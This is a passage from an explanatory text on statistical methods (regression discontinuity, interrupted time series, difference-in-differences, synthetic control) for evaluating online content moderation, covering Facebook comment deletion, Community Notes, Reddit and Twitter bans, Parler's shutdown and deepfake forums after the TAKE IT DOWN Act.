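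The comparison of German and Austrian tweets has less room for error because its estimate is only about 2 points. If the gap between the two groups had ever shifted by that much from one quarter to the next before 2018, an equal shift afterwards could explain the whole effect. The method also assumes that later disturbances are of kinds that also occurred earlier. The Freedom Party was in opposition throughout the earlier part of the study, so those quarters can't show how its followers' tweets would change once it was in government.

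## Cut-offs and delays in automated moderation

Economists studying NetzDG had to compare Germans with people outside Germany, or some groups of Germans with others. Automated moderation often allows a comparison within a single platform. A classifier scores how likely each post is to break a rule, and the platform acts on posts above a cut-off. Two comments that score 0.899 and 0.901 are almost the same, but if the cut-off is 0.9, the platform deletes only the second. Researchers can compare what happens after comments just below and just above the cut-off, a design called regression discontinuity. Chatbot filters and age limits create the same kind of cut-off. Where humans moderate, researchers can sometimes use the delay before a moderator acts.

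### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

*Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2026) explains the design with a medical example. Emergency doctors often order a scan that uses contrast dye when a blood test for clotting comes back above 500 nanograms per millilitre. Goulden and colleagues studied whether the dye harms the kidneys. Among all 156,028 patients, those above the cut-off were about 60 years old on average and those below it about 50, so a plain comparison would have mixed up the effect of the dye with the effect of age. Near the cut-off, the two groups were much closer in age. Patients can't control their exact test result, so those just above and just below the cut-off probably also resembled each other in ways that nobody measured.

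In a sharp design, everyone above the cut-off gets the treatment and nobody below it does. If S is the score, c the cut-off and Y the outcome, the treatment effect at the cut-off is the jump in the average outcome:

effect at c = lim(s↓c) E[Y | S = s] − lim(s↑c) E[Y | S = s]

E[Y | S = s] is the average outcome among cases with score s. The first term is the value this average approaches as the score falls towards the cut-off c, and the second is the value it approaches as the score rises towards c. The formula assumes that the average outcome would have changed smoothly at c if the treatment had not changed there. The average can still rise or fall with the score. For example, people who write higher-scoring comments may be angrier, but there is no reason to expect anger to jump at exactly 0.9.

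Few cases lie exactly at the cut-off, so researchers usually fit a straight line on each side, give the nearest cases the most weight, and measure the gap between the lines at the cut-off. They also have to choose a bandwidth, the range of scores to include. A wider bandwidth includes more cases and makes the estimate less noisy, but researchers may then mistake a curve for a jump.

### When the platform does not always follow the rule

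In a fuzzy design, crossing the cut-off changes the chance of treatment but does not fully determine whether it happens. For example, a platform may delete some comments that score below the cut-off because users reported them, and leave up some that score above it because another system exempted them.

| | Just below the cut-off | Just above | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors who later break a rule | 5.0% | 4.4% | −0.6 points |
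| Comments that the platform deletes | 10% | 70% | +60 points |

Comparing authors of deleted comments with the other authors would bring selection back in, because the comments that users report may be the nastiest. The fuzzy estimate instead divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the chance of treatment:

effect of deletion = −0.6 points ÷ 0.60 = −1.0 point

With 1,000 authors on each side of the cut-off, the platform deletes 600 more comments above it than below, and 6 fewer authors above it go on to break a rule. That is one fewer rule-breaking author for every 100 extra deletions. The estimate applies only to comments whose deletion depends on which side of the cut-off they fall. It is valid only if crossing the cut-off affects later behaviour solely through deletion and never protects a comment from deletion.

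Dividing by the jump in treatment also magnifies uncertainty. In the study by Goulden and colleagues, doctors often departed from the 500-nanogram rule. Crossing the cut-off changed a standard measure of kidney function by −0.1 (95 percent confidence interval −1.2 to 1.1), while the estimated effect of the scan itself was −0.4 (95 percent confidence interval −4.9 to 4.0). Even with 156,028 patients, the study could not rule out a moderate harm or a moderate benefit.

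### Deleted comments on Facebook

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) uses a fuzzy design to study a Facebook classifier that scores comments for threats and incitement to violence. Facebook hides a comment that scores above one threshold, so that readers see it only if they change a setting. Above a higher threshold, Facebook deletes the comment and warns its author. The data covered 412 million public comments by 1.3 million American adults in the summer of 2022. For each user, the researchers took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold, then counted the user's later comments and how many of those Facebook hid or deleted.

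Among users with no recent violations, those just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted in the following week. Deletion lowered this number by 0.12, or about half. It also led users to post 4.6 fewer comments, down from an average of 13, so part of the improvement came from people posting less. Dividing the number of comments hidden or deleted by the number posted suggests that the share breaking a rule fell by roughly a quarter.

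Over 28 days, deletion reduced the number of later hidden or deleted comments by 0.19. The effect on posting shrank to 2 fewer comments and was no longer statistically significant. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking rules but not from commenting. The evidence for the first claim is stronger, because the confidence interval for posting runs from 10 fewer comments to 6 more. The 28-day sample had 60,175 users and the one-week sample had 162,149, so the two estimates describe partly different people.

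Deletion also seemed to calm the rest of the discussion. In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, Facebook later hid or deleted an average of 1.5 comments when the first borderline comment fell just below the deletion threshold. Deleting that comment lowered the average by 0.95, or by 0.88 counting only other people's comments. The estimates for longer threads were too imprecise to show much.

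The effect on other people is surprisingly large, given that Facebook normally hides comments just below the deletion threshold, so most readers would not have seen the comment either way. One explanation is that commenters who were warned stopped provoking others in the thread. The effect could also be much smaller than estimated, since the confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 1.53 fewer violations.

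Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on its author or on the thread. This might mean the warning matters more than removing the comment from view, but the hiding threshold is lower, so the estimates for hiding and deletion describe different comments. The design also can't separate the effect of deletion from that of the warning, because both begin at the same score. Users who had recently broken a rule also lost the ability to post for a day.

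The researchers counted only the violations that Facebook caught. As in the studies of hateful tweets, users switching to coded language could therefore explain part of the fall.

Cheng worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and the study depended on company data. Outsiders can't see the classifier's scores or the comments that Facebook deletes within moments. With the scores, the team could check that comments did not bunch on one side of a threshold, as they would if users were adjusting their wording to escape deletion. The team also repeated the analysis on users' behaviour before the borderline comment and found no jump, as expected if users on either side of the threshold were alike. The team did not have to deliberately leave threats online for an experiment.

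### Community Notes on X

X, formerly Twitter, publishes much more of its fact-checking data. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. An algorithm gives a high score only to notes that people with differing views rate as helpful. X shows a note to all users once its score reaches 0.40. Because X publishes the ratings and the code, outsiders can recompute the scores.

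*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) uses the publication cut-off to test whether having a first note published encourages new volunteers to write another. About 69 percent of people whose first note fell just short of the cut-off wrote again. Publication raised this share by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, so publication could have no effect or a large one.

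X keeps a published note up until its score drops below 0.39, so notes between 0.39 and 0.40 are a mixture of published and unpublished. The researchers therefore used a donut design, leaving out all notes within 0.01 of the cut-off. They also had to use each note's final score, because working out its score at every moment would have taken far more computing power than they had. A note that ended at 0.37 may once have stood at 0.41, so they used a fuzzy design. A problem remains because people who see a published note can rate it and so change its final score. The score is then partly a result of publication, and authors on either side of the cut-off may no longer be comparable.

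A note's effect on the post it is attached to is more important for the spread of misinformation. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) compared misleading posts whose notes scored above and below 0.40 and found no clear jump in engagement. Researchers who followed posts over time have since found large effects.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 6,757 posts on X that received a note. They compared each post with a synthetic control built from posts whose proposed notes X never published. The controls were matched on earlier growth in reposts, likes, replies and views. In the 48 hours after a note appeared, posts gained 46.1 percent fewer reposts and 13.5 percent fewer views than their controls. Over a post's whole life, the reductions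 were only 11.6 percent for reposts and 5.5 percent for views.

These figures differ because of timing. The average post would have collected 2,234 reposts without a note, and the note prevented 259 of them, or about 12 percent. Those 259 are 46.1 percent of the reposts that would have come after the note, so about three-quarters of all reposts had already happened. This probably helps explain why the earlier study found no jump at the cut-off, since a 12 percent effect on total engagement is much harder to detect than a 46 percent effect on engagement after the note.

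*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) found an even larger effect using difference-in-differences. The researchers compared 40,968 posts, matching those with notes to similar posts without them, and estimated that a note cut reposts by 62 percent over the next 12 hours. The effect was about 25 percent in the programme's first two months and about 70 percent by the twenty-first month. Slaughter and colleagues collected their data in the spring of 2023, before much of that growth, which may explain some of the difference between the two estimates. Notes also arrived late: the median note appeared 18 hours after the post, while posts with notes received, on average, half of their first 36 hours' reposts within about 6 hours.

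Both teams used posts with unpublished notes as controls, so their estimates could be confounded. If a newspaper debunks a rumour, for example, volunteers may agree on a note at the same time as readers stop sharing the post, whether or not the note appears. Matching posts on their earlier growth does not remove this problem. X's own randomised test is reassuring because it assigned at random who saw the notes. Slaughter and colleagues report that people who saw them were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost the misinformation. That test measured individual decisions. The total effect on spread can be larger, because each person who doesn't repost also keeps the post from their followers.

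Notes also make authors more likely to delete their posts. Chuai and colleagues used the 0.40 cut-off to estimate that a published note roughly doubles the odds of deletion. If 10 percent of authors would have deleted their posts without a note, about 18 percent would do so with one. Gao, Zhang and Rui (2025), in *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?*, also used a regression discontinuity design and found that authors were more likely to withdraw a post when X displayed a note on it.

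### Slow moderators on ChangeMyView

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Its moderators judge comments by hand, so there is no score cut-off to use. They removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018 for faults such as hostility or lack of substance. Each removal counts as a formal warning, and a third within six months brings a temporary ban. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) asked in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* whether a removal improves the author's later behaviour.

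They began with an interrupted time series, which compares the trend in someone's behaviour before and after an event:

y(i) = β0 + β1·i + β2·x(i) + β3·i·x(i)

Here i numbers a user's comments, from −10 to −1 before the offending comment and from 1 to 10 after it. The variable x(i) is 0 before the offending comment and 1 after it. β0 is the starting level, β1 is the trend before the comment, β2 is the jump and β3 is the change in the trend. Across 2,752 removals, users broke fewer rules afterwards, swore less and changed other people's minds more often.

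At the break in the series, the user broke a rule and a moderator then removed the comment. A time series can't separate the effects of these two events because it includes nobody who broke a rule and escaped moderation. The great apparent success of moderation may therefore reflect users calming down on their own, as people often do after breaking a rule at the height of a quarrel. In this forum, users' rate of rule-breaking had been climbing before the offending comment, which fits that explanation.

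When removal is delayed, users whose offending comments are still up can serve as a comparison group for a few hours. About 40 percent of removals took more than two hours, and some users kept commenting in the meantime. Srinivasan and colleagues compared each user's last comment before the removal with the first one after it. To account for users calming down over time, they paired each user with someone whose offending comment stayed up slightly longer, and compared that person's comments from the same times, when the offending comment was still up.

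Suppose moderators act after three hours in one group and after four in the other. Just before the three-hour mark, 20 percent of comments in both groups break a rule. Just after it, the share is 12 percent in the first group and 17 percent in the second. Because the share fell by 3 points in the second group before moderators acted there, 3 points of the first group's 8-point fall would have happened anyway, and the removal accounts for the other 5.

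With the real data, rule-breaking fell significantly more after a removal than in the comparison group, both in the same discussion (1,139 pairs) and in other discussions (775 pairs). The design gave no good evidence for the other improvements. After a removal, for instance, users wrote longer comments in the same discussion, but so did the comparison group. The samples were small, and the researchers could use only one comment before and one after, so they may have missed modest or slower effects.

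The design assumes that the length of the delay is unrelated to how the user would behave. This assumption could fail if moderators reach the worst comments first, although the two groups broke rules at similar rates beforehand. The results also leave out people who stopped commenting, and users left the forum somewhat more often after a removal. The researchers describe the study as exploratory. They examined five other measures of behaviour and dropped them from the final paper, which makes a chance finding more likely.

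Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could not have used delays, because Facebook's system acts immediately. Both teams found less rule-breaking after a removal, even though they studied different platforms and used designs that can fail for different reasons. This agreement makes the finding more credible than either study alone.

### What an estimate at the cut-off can't tell

A regression discontinuity estimate is local, meaning that it describes cases near the cut-off. The Facebook results concern comments that scored near the deletion threshold. Someone who posts an explicit death threat may react differently to its deletion, and the study has no comparable death threats that Facebook left up. The estimate is therefore useful for deciding whether to move the threshold slightly, but not for deciding whether to delete comments at all.

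People may also learn where the cut-off is. If careful users reword their comments until they score 0.89, those just below the cut-off will be more calculating than those just above, and the comparison will no longer be valid. It remains valid if people can influence their scores but not control them exactly, just as students can raise their exam marks by studying but can't choose between 69 and 70. Researchers check for manipulation by looking for a pile-up of cases on one side of the cut-off, although they can miss it if some people move up while others move down.

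Cut-offs also vary. In the study of contrast dye, some hospitals used 460 or 470 instead of 500, and the researchers could account for this because they knew which cut-off applied to each patient. A platform that retrains its classifier changes what a score of 0.9 means, and it may move the cut-off at the same time. An analyst who misses the change will count some treated cases as untreated and underestimate the jump.

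### When people face the same cut-off again and again

An active Facebook user writes hundreds of comments, and each one gets a score. If the first deletion makes someone more careful, their later comments score lower and Facebook deletes fewer of them. The usual formula assumes that treatment can't affect the score, but here each score after the first may depend on earlier deletions.

Ghosh and Wager (2025), in *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs*, propose estimating a different quantity, the marginal policy effect. This is how much outcomes would change for each additional treatment if the platform lowered the cut-off slightly and kept it there.

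marginal policy effect = change in total outcomes ÷ change in total treatments

Researchers take every occasion when a person's score was close to the cut-off and add up that person's outcomes and treatments from then on, giving less weight to later periods. They estimate the jump in each total at the cut-off, then divide the jump in outcomes by the jump in treatments. When each person gets only one score, the result equals the ordinary jump.

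In one of Ghosh and Wager's simulations, treating a person at the cut-off improves a health score by 1 in the next period, and much of this gain carries over into later periods. An ordinary analysis of the next period gives an effect of 1, while the marginal policy effect is about 3.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues captured some of these later effects by following users for up to 28 days. But they started from one borderline comment per user, whereas a lower threshold would apply to every comment the user wrote afterwards, so their estimates don't directly measure the effect of lowering the threshold.

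### When the rule changes how people behave

A deletion rule can also affect people whose comments the platform never deletes. Users who know about it may write more carefully, switch to coded language or leave. Regression discontinuity doesn't measure these effects, because users with comments just above and just below the cut-off are subject to the same rule.

Imai, Nishida and Okamoto (2026) show in *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* how to measure such reactions when people are randomly assigned different cut-offs. They reanalyzed an experiment in Malawi that offered some students about ten dollars for scoring in the top 15 percent on an exam, and made no such offer to a control group. The outcome was performance on a test nine months after the exam.

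Comparing students just above and below the cut-off gives the effect of receiving the money. To find the effect of the offer itself, Imai and colleagues compared students who just missed the award with students of the same rank in the control group. Neither received money, but only those in the first group had been competing for it. For students at the cut-off, the two effects add up to the effect of the policy:

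−0.69 (whole policy) = +0.42 (receiving the award) − 1.11 (competing for it)

An analyst who looked only at the cut-off would conclude that the scholarship helped, but the policy as a whole may have lowered scores. One possible reason is discouragement, since the original experimenters found that the offer reduced motivation among all but the initially strongest students.

The confidence interval for the effect of the whole policy runs from −1.26 to 0.89, which includes zero, and the benefit of the award is statistically significant with one choice of bandwidth but not with another. The comparison by rank also assumes that the offer did not change the order in which students finished. When Imai and colleagues relaxed this assumption, the estimated effect of competing stayed negative, between −1.50 and −1.07.

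In moderation, the reaction to the rule could work in the other direction. Andres and Slivko thought that NetzDG had led Germans to write more carefully. No comparison around a deletion threshold could detect such a benefit, but their comparison between countries could, because the Austrian users were subject to a different rule. A platform could get similar evidence by randomly assigning different deletion thresholds to separate communities, telling users which rule applies, and comparing whole communities, including the people whose comments never came near the cut-off.

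## Bans and shutdowns: does the harm stop or move?

When Facebook deletes someone's comment, that person usually keeps using Facebook, so the company can observe how they behave afterwards. But people may respond to a ban on an account or a whole community by moving to another service, where the platform can't observe them. If they behave there as they did before, the harm has been displaced, and the ban can look like a success in the platform's own data while making little difference to the victims.

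### One ban, three effects

Suppose a platform bans the members of a hateful community. The numbers below are invented. Each is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the ban.

| Hateful posts per week | On the platform | On other services | Everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| By banned users | −900 | +500 | −400 |
| By everyone else | −50 | +100 | +50 |
| By all users | −950 | +600 | −350 |

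Posts on the platform fall by 950, including 50 fewer from people who stayed and no longer had the banned users encouraging them. The banned users' own posts fall by only 400 overall, because they now write 500 elsewhere. Their arrival also prompts people on the other services to write 100 more, so the total across all services falls by 350. A researcher who had only the platform's data would overstate the benefit almost threefold.

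Post counts are also an imperfect measure of harm. The 600 extra posts may reach fewer people on an obscure site, or they may reach people who are more willing to act on them.

### Quarantines and bans on Reddit

Reddit is divided into communities called subreddits. One of its milder measures against a whole subreddit is a quarantine, which leaves the subreddit open but hides it from search results and recommendations and puts a warning screen in front of it. In *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit*, Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) studied what happened when Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist subreddit, in September 2018 and r/The_Donald, a subreddit for supporters of Donald Trump, in June 2019. They fitted an interrupted time series to the six months before and after each quarantine, then checked whether the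 changes exceeded those in 100 control subreddits.

The number of people posting for the first time fell by 79.5 percent in r/TheRedPill and by 58 percent in r/The_Donald. The researchers tracked 1,300 misogynistic terms in r/TheRedPill and 100 racist terms in r/The_Donald, and found little change in how often existing members used them. But total posting fell by 52 percent in r/TheRedPill, so an unchanged rate of misogynistic language would mean about half as many misogynistic posts there. Total posting barely changed in r/The_Donald.

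Some of the missing newcomers may have joined a related subreddit. The researchers chose controls that shared many members with the quarantined subreddits. One control was r/asktrp, where people put personal questions to followers of r/TheRedPill's philosophy. If newcomers went there instead, recruitment partly moved within Reddit, and the comparison with the controls overstated the quarantine's effect.

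On June 29, 2020, Reddit banned about 2,000 subreddits, including r/The_Donald, in what is known as the Great Ban. In *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention*, Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2025) followed 16,540 regular members of the 15 most popular of these subreddits. Since nobody could post there after the ban, the researchers compared what these people wrote in the rest of Reddit during the seven months before and after it. Their difference-in-differences analysis used a baseline group of 16,937 people from three large subreddits that Reddit had not banned.

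In the seven months after the ban, 15.6 percent of the affected users wrote nothing on Reddit, compared with about 2 percent of the baseline group. Those who left had been more toxic than those who stayed, averaging 0.167 against 0.147 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. Among those who stayed, the ban lowered the average score by 0.006, or 4.1 percent.

The ban probably caused somewhat less than the whole gap in departures, because the baseline users were more active to begin with. In the seven months before the ban, they had written about 1,090 comments each outside their own subreddits, while the affected users had written about 500. Very active users are less likely to stop posting for seven months, even without a ban.

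The average change was small, but some users' scores rose or fell sharply. For 5 percent of the users who stayed, the toxicity score rose by more than 0.1, which is about 70 percent of the average score. A few scores will always jump by chance, particularly among people who write little. But sharp increases outnumbered sharp decreases, even when Cima and colleagues looked only at people who wrote steadily before and after the ban. They describe the users who became much more toxic as resentful, and found that most of them did not become more active or attract more engagement, which limited the damage.

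The study covers the effect on Reddit well, but it doesn't follow the 2,577 people who left. Cima and colleagues think these people probably moved to other platforms, and have no data on where they went or what they wrote there.

### Removing leaders and removing thousands of accounts

A platform can also remove a community's leaders but leave the community in place. Thomas and Wahedi (*Disrupting hate*, 2023) studied six occasions when Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. They tracked what 26,359 people in the organisations' audiences read and wrote each day. The date of each removal depended on how long investigators took to gather evidence, so the audiences of organisations Facebook had not yet acted against could serve as controls for the others.

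After a removal, people in the audience saw about 10 percent less hateful content, a drop of almost half a piece per day from an average of 4.9. They also saw less hate from people whom Facebook had not removed, so the drop was not only due to the loss of the leaders' own posts. At first, however, the quarter of the audience that had seen the most of the leaders' content saw and wrote more hateful content. Over 73 days, the effect on them also became a reduction.

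The timing makes this comparison fairly convincing, but it covers only six removals. The study period included the start of the George Floyd protests, when views of hateful content rose in all the audiences. If the protests affected some audiences more than others, six is too few for the differences to average out. Both researchers worked for Meta, and outsiders can't get the individual-level data.

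Thomas and Wahedi had no data from other platforms either. They argue that the initial backlash is evidence against quick displacement, because followers who could easily find the organisation elsewhere would have used Facebook less. This argument is weak because someone can join a Telegram channel and still post angrily on Facebook.

Twitter carried out a much larger purge in January 2021, banning about 70,000 accounts, including President Trump's, after the attack on the US Capitol. Danelski (2024), in *Banning misinformation tweeters improved online discourse*, describes a study in *Nature* by McCabe and colleagues, who tracked more than half a million American Twitter users matched with voter records. Twitter banned 1,361 of them. According to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*, these users had shared 24 percent of the misinformation in the panel,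 so their removal alone would have cut the total by almost a quarter.

McCabe and colleagues also found changes among people whom Twitter did not ban. After the bans, followers of the banned accounts went from sharing more links to misinformation sites than the average panel member to sharing fewer. Many heavy sharers left voluntarily. Of the roughly 650 panel members who shared material from QAnon, a conspiracy movement, only about 200 remained two weeks later.

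The followers' change of behaviour is harder to attribute to the ban. People who followed the banned accounts were probably more absorbed than others in the dispute over the election, which lost much of its purpose when Joe Biden took office on January 20. They might have shared less misinformation even without the ban. Miller and Hendrix (2024) report in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* that McCabe and colleagues could not reliably estimate the size of the effect, because so much else happened at the time.

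Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, tried to address this problem by comparing 1,778 Twitter accounts with similar accounts on Reddit, whose owners lived through the same events. They scored the political slant of the news these accounts shared. On Twitter, the links became more extreme immediately after the ban, then drifted back towards the centre. The Reddit accounts showed neither change. This does not contradict the fall in misinformation, because an article can be very partisan and still be accurate.

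Reddit is a loose comparison, and Buntain and Snegovaya say the two platforms probably would not have followed parallel trends. By April 2022, 443 of the Twitter accounts were no longer active, and conservatives were more likely to have stopped, so the later drift towards the centre may partly reflect who remained.

### Following people to other services

To measure displacement, researchers have to find the same people or communities elsewhere. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021) did this in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* for r/The_Donald, a community of Trump supporters, and r/Incels, a misogynistic community. Both had set up their own websites when Reddit acted against them. On the new sites, both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers than on Reddit. Posts by the r/The_Donald community also became more toxic.

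A smaller but angrier community may still produce less hate in total. If the number of posts falls by half and the share that is hateful rises by half, the number of hateful posts falls by a quarter. But some members may have moved to other services, and the study would have missed them because it compared each subreddit only with its main successor. It also left out people who read without posting, who may be far more numerous.

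Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) studied the January 2021 shutdown of Parler in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*, using data from people whom the Nielsen Company paid to let it track their devices. The data included visits to Parler and ten other fringe services, such as Gab, Rumble, Telegram and 4chan, whether or not the visitor posted anything. The researchers compared 344 people who used Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who used other fringe services but spent less than three minutes on Parler.

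| Change in the chance of a visit on a given day | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe services | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |

Across all fringe services, the change was small and not statistically significant. The two rows of the table don't add up to this total because one person can visit several services on the same day.

Of these studies, this one gives the most direct evidence of displacement because it follows the same people from one service to others. But with 344 Parler users, it could have missed a modest net fall. Twitter's purge came three days before the shutdown and may have affected Parler users more than the controls, so some of the move to Gab and Rumble may have been a response to the purge rather than the shutdown. Visits also don't measure harm, because the material a person finds on the new service may be milder or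 worse than on the old one.

Bans on individuals may work better than closing a whole site. Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming reduces overall attention to online figures* describes a study of 101 influencers. One year after a ban, attention to them had fallen by 64 percent on Google and by 43 percent on Wikipedia. These measures don't depend on where the influencer went next, so they help detect displacement. But they may miss loyal followers, who can open a Telegram channel without searching. Platforms also tend to ban people at the height of a scandal, when public curiosity would soon have faded anyway, so the result depends on how well the researchers' comparison accounts for that.

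Migration can also bring harm back to the original platform. Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warn that people who move to fringe sites may become more radical there and that harmful content can spill back onto mainstream platforms (*Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities*, 2023). An analyst who counts only the people who left would miss this returning harm.

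### A synthetic control for deepfake forums

The same question arises for deepfake pornography, meaning AI-generated sexual images of real people made without their consent. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes MrDeepfakes as the most prominent marketplace for sexual deepfakes. The site shut down one week after the House of Representatives passed the bill on April 28, 2025. Its operators said that a critical service provider had withdrawn, and nobody has established whether the bill was the reason.

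Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened on three other sites. One is 4chan, an anonymous forum. They call the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending visitors there. They treated the vote and the shutdown as a single event and counted posts for 23 weeks afterwards.

The researchers needed to estimate how many deepfake posts there would have been without the event. No other section of these sites was an obvious match, so they built a synthetic control by combining subforums for other kinds of pornography on the same site. The units combined in a synthetic control are called donors.

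synthetic control in week t = w(1)·Y(1,t) + w(2)·Y(2,t) + … + w(J)·Y(J,t)

Y(j,t) is the number of posts in donor j in week t, J is the number of donors and w(j) is donor j's weight. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Researchers choose the weights that make the weighted mix of donors match the affected unit's post counts as closely as possible before the event, then keep them fixed. The estimated effect in each later week is the gap between the affected unit and the mix.

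| New posts | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3, after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake subforum | 100 | 110 | 150 |
| Donor A | 80 | 100 | 110 |
| Donor B | 120 | 120 | 130 |
| Half of A plus half of B | 100 | 110 | 120 |

Neither donor resembles the deepfake subforum on its own, but their average matches it exactly in both early weeks. In week 3 the average is 120 posts and the subforum has 150, so the estimated effect of the event is 30 extra posts. The method assumes that the average would have kept matching the subforum without the event, and that neither the event nor anything else disturbed the donors.

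A gap always appears, because no mix predicts perfectly. To judge whether a gap is unusually large, researchers run placebo tests, like the one that compared Germany's hate crimes with those of 21 other countries. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro built a synthetic control for each donor in turn from the other donors, and calculated how much worse the fit became after the event:

error ratio = average squared gap after the event ÷ average squared gap before it

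For the deepfake subforum on Website A, this ratio was 79, so the typical weekly gap after the event was about nine times as large as before it. None of the 26 donors in the placebo test had a higher ratio. If the subforum had been no different from the others, it would have had a 1 in 27 chance of having the highest ratio, which gives a p-value of 0.037.

These are the results for posts. The average volumes are rough, and come from dividing each section's total by the length of the study.

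| Section | Average posts per week | Average weekly gap | Rank in the placebo test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | about 1,500 | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | about 900 | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | about 210 | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | about 470 | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | about 10,000 | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

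Website A also gained 111 more newly active contributors a week than its synthetic control, and the "AI-generated" section of Website B gained 11. Newly active contributors were those who had not posted for two months, so some were returning members.

People use the 4chan board to ask others to find or make sexual images. In a random sample of 1,000 posts that opened a thread, 86 percent asked for a sexual fake, often of a girlfriend, colleague or classmate. But the gap of 3,294 posts includes replies. Threads on this board averaged about 12 posts, so the gap corresponds to roughly 280 extra threads a week.

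Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure on deepfakes mainly moved them to other sites. In their data, deepfake posting on these sites did not visibly fall after the vote and the shutdown, but it is less clear that these events caused the increases.

### What else could explain the increases

On Website A, deepfake posts began to rise above the synthetic control in mid-March, and the gap was obvious by mid-April, before the House voted. MrDeepfakes was still open then, so its closure can't have caused this part of the rise. Users may have anticipated the Act and moved early to a site that, as far as the researchers could tell, ignores removal requests. Another possible cause is Britain's Online Safety Act, which required websites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content by March 16.

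Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the analysis with March 16 as the starting date. The average gap was similar, at 763 posts, and the error ratio rose from 79 to 635. They take this as a sign that the result does not depend on the exact date. But the ratio rose because the synthetic control fitted much better before March 16 than in the six weeks after. Any cause that began in March would produce the same pattern, including one unrelated to either law.

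The 4chan result has a different problem, which is that the site was offline from April 14 until April 25, three days before the vote. Posting on the request board and in its synthetic control then took until about May 19 to recover. Because the outage affected all of 4chan, the synthetic control removes the effects the boards shared, but not differences in how they recovered. For instance, people who want a particular image may have saved up their requests or returned sooner than people who browse.

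The placebo test for 4chan is also weak. Only ten boards were left in the comparison, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.10. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mark the result as significant because it reached this minimum. But the request board would come first one time in ten even if there were no effect, so the result is only modest evidence.

MrDeepfakes may also have been too small to account for the rise. Han and colleagues counted 48,734 posts there, or about 134 a week over the site's seven years. The gaps on Websites A and B add up to 840 posts a week, more than six times as many. The average of 134 is rough because the count omits the site's last months and posting may have grown over time. But even if the count covered only five years, the average would be below 190 a week. Relocation could explain the whole rise only if MrDeepfakes had become far busier than its average, its former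 users posted much more on the new sites, or people who had only looked at images there began to post.

Better image generators are a plausible alternative. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of particular people, which users had downloaded nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Of the more than 2,000 models the researchers examined in detail, 96 percent targeted women. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that a growing share of paid requests on Civitai, a site for sharing such models, were for sexual or other explicit material.

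If these tools improved or spread in the spring of 2025, AI-made images would have multiplied on any forum that allowed them. We could not detect this from the donors, because a better image generator would have much less effect on subforums for ordinary photographs and videos. The placebo tests would not help either, because they show that the AI sections changed more than other sections did, which better tools would also cause. A donor with AI-made pornography of invented characters would be more informative, because the same tools would affect it but it would contain no real victims for the Act to protect.

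The results within Website B also fit this explanation better than displacement. Its "AI-generated" tag covers anything made with AI, so it can include images of people who don't exist. The "Fakes" tag, for images altered to look like someone else, is closer to what MrDeepfakes offered, and it showed no unusual rise. But users choose the tags themselves, and some may have stopped using "Fakes" or "Celebrities" after the vote to avoid attention. The fall in "Celebrities" is compatible with that, though it was not statistically significant.

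The Act may have deterred some people from posting while the closure of MrDeepfakes brought in others, and the study can estimate only the net effect. It also can't measure the total across all services, because people trade deepfakes in private channels and on sites the researchers did not examine.

### Enforcement after the study

The study's data end in September 2025, but platforms had until May 2026 to set up the removal process that the Act requires. The results therefore describe how people reacted to the prospect of enforcement. Posters who did not react to a vote in Congress might change their behavior once sites began to delete their images.

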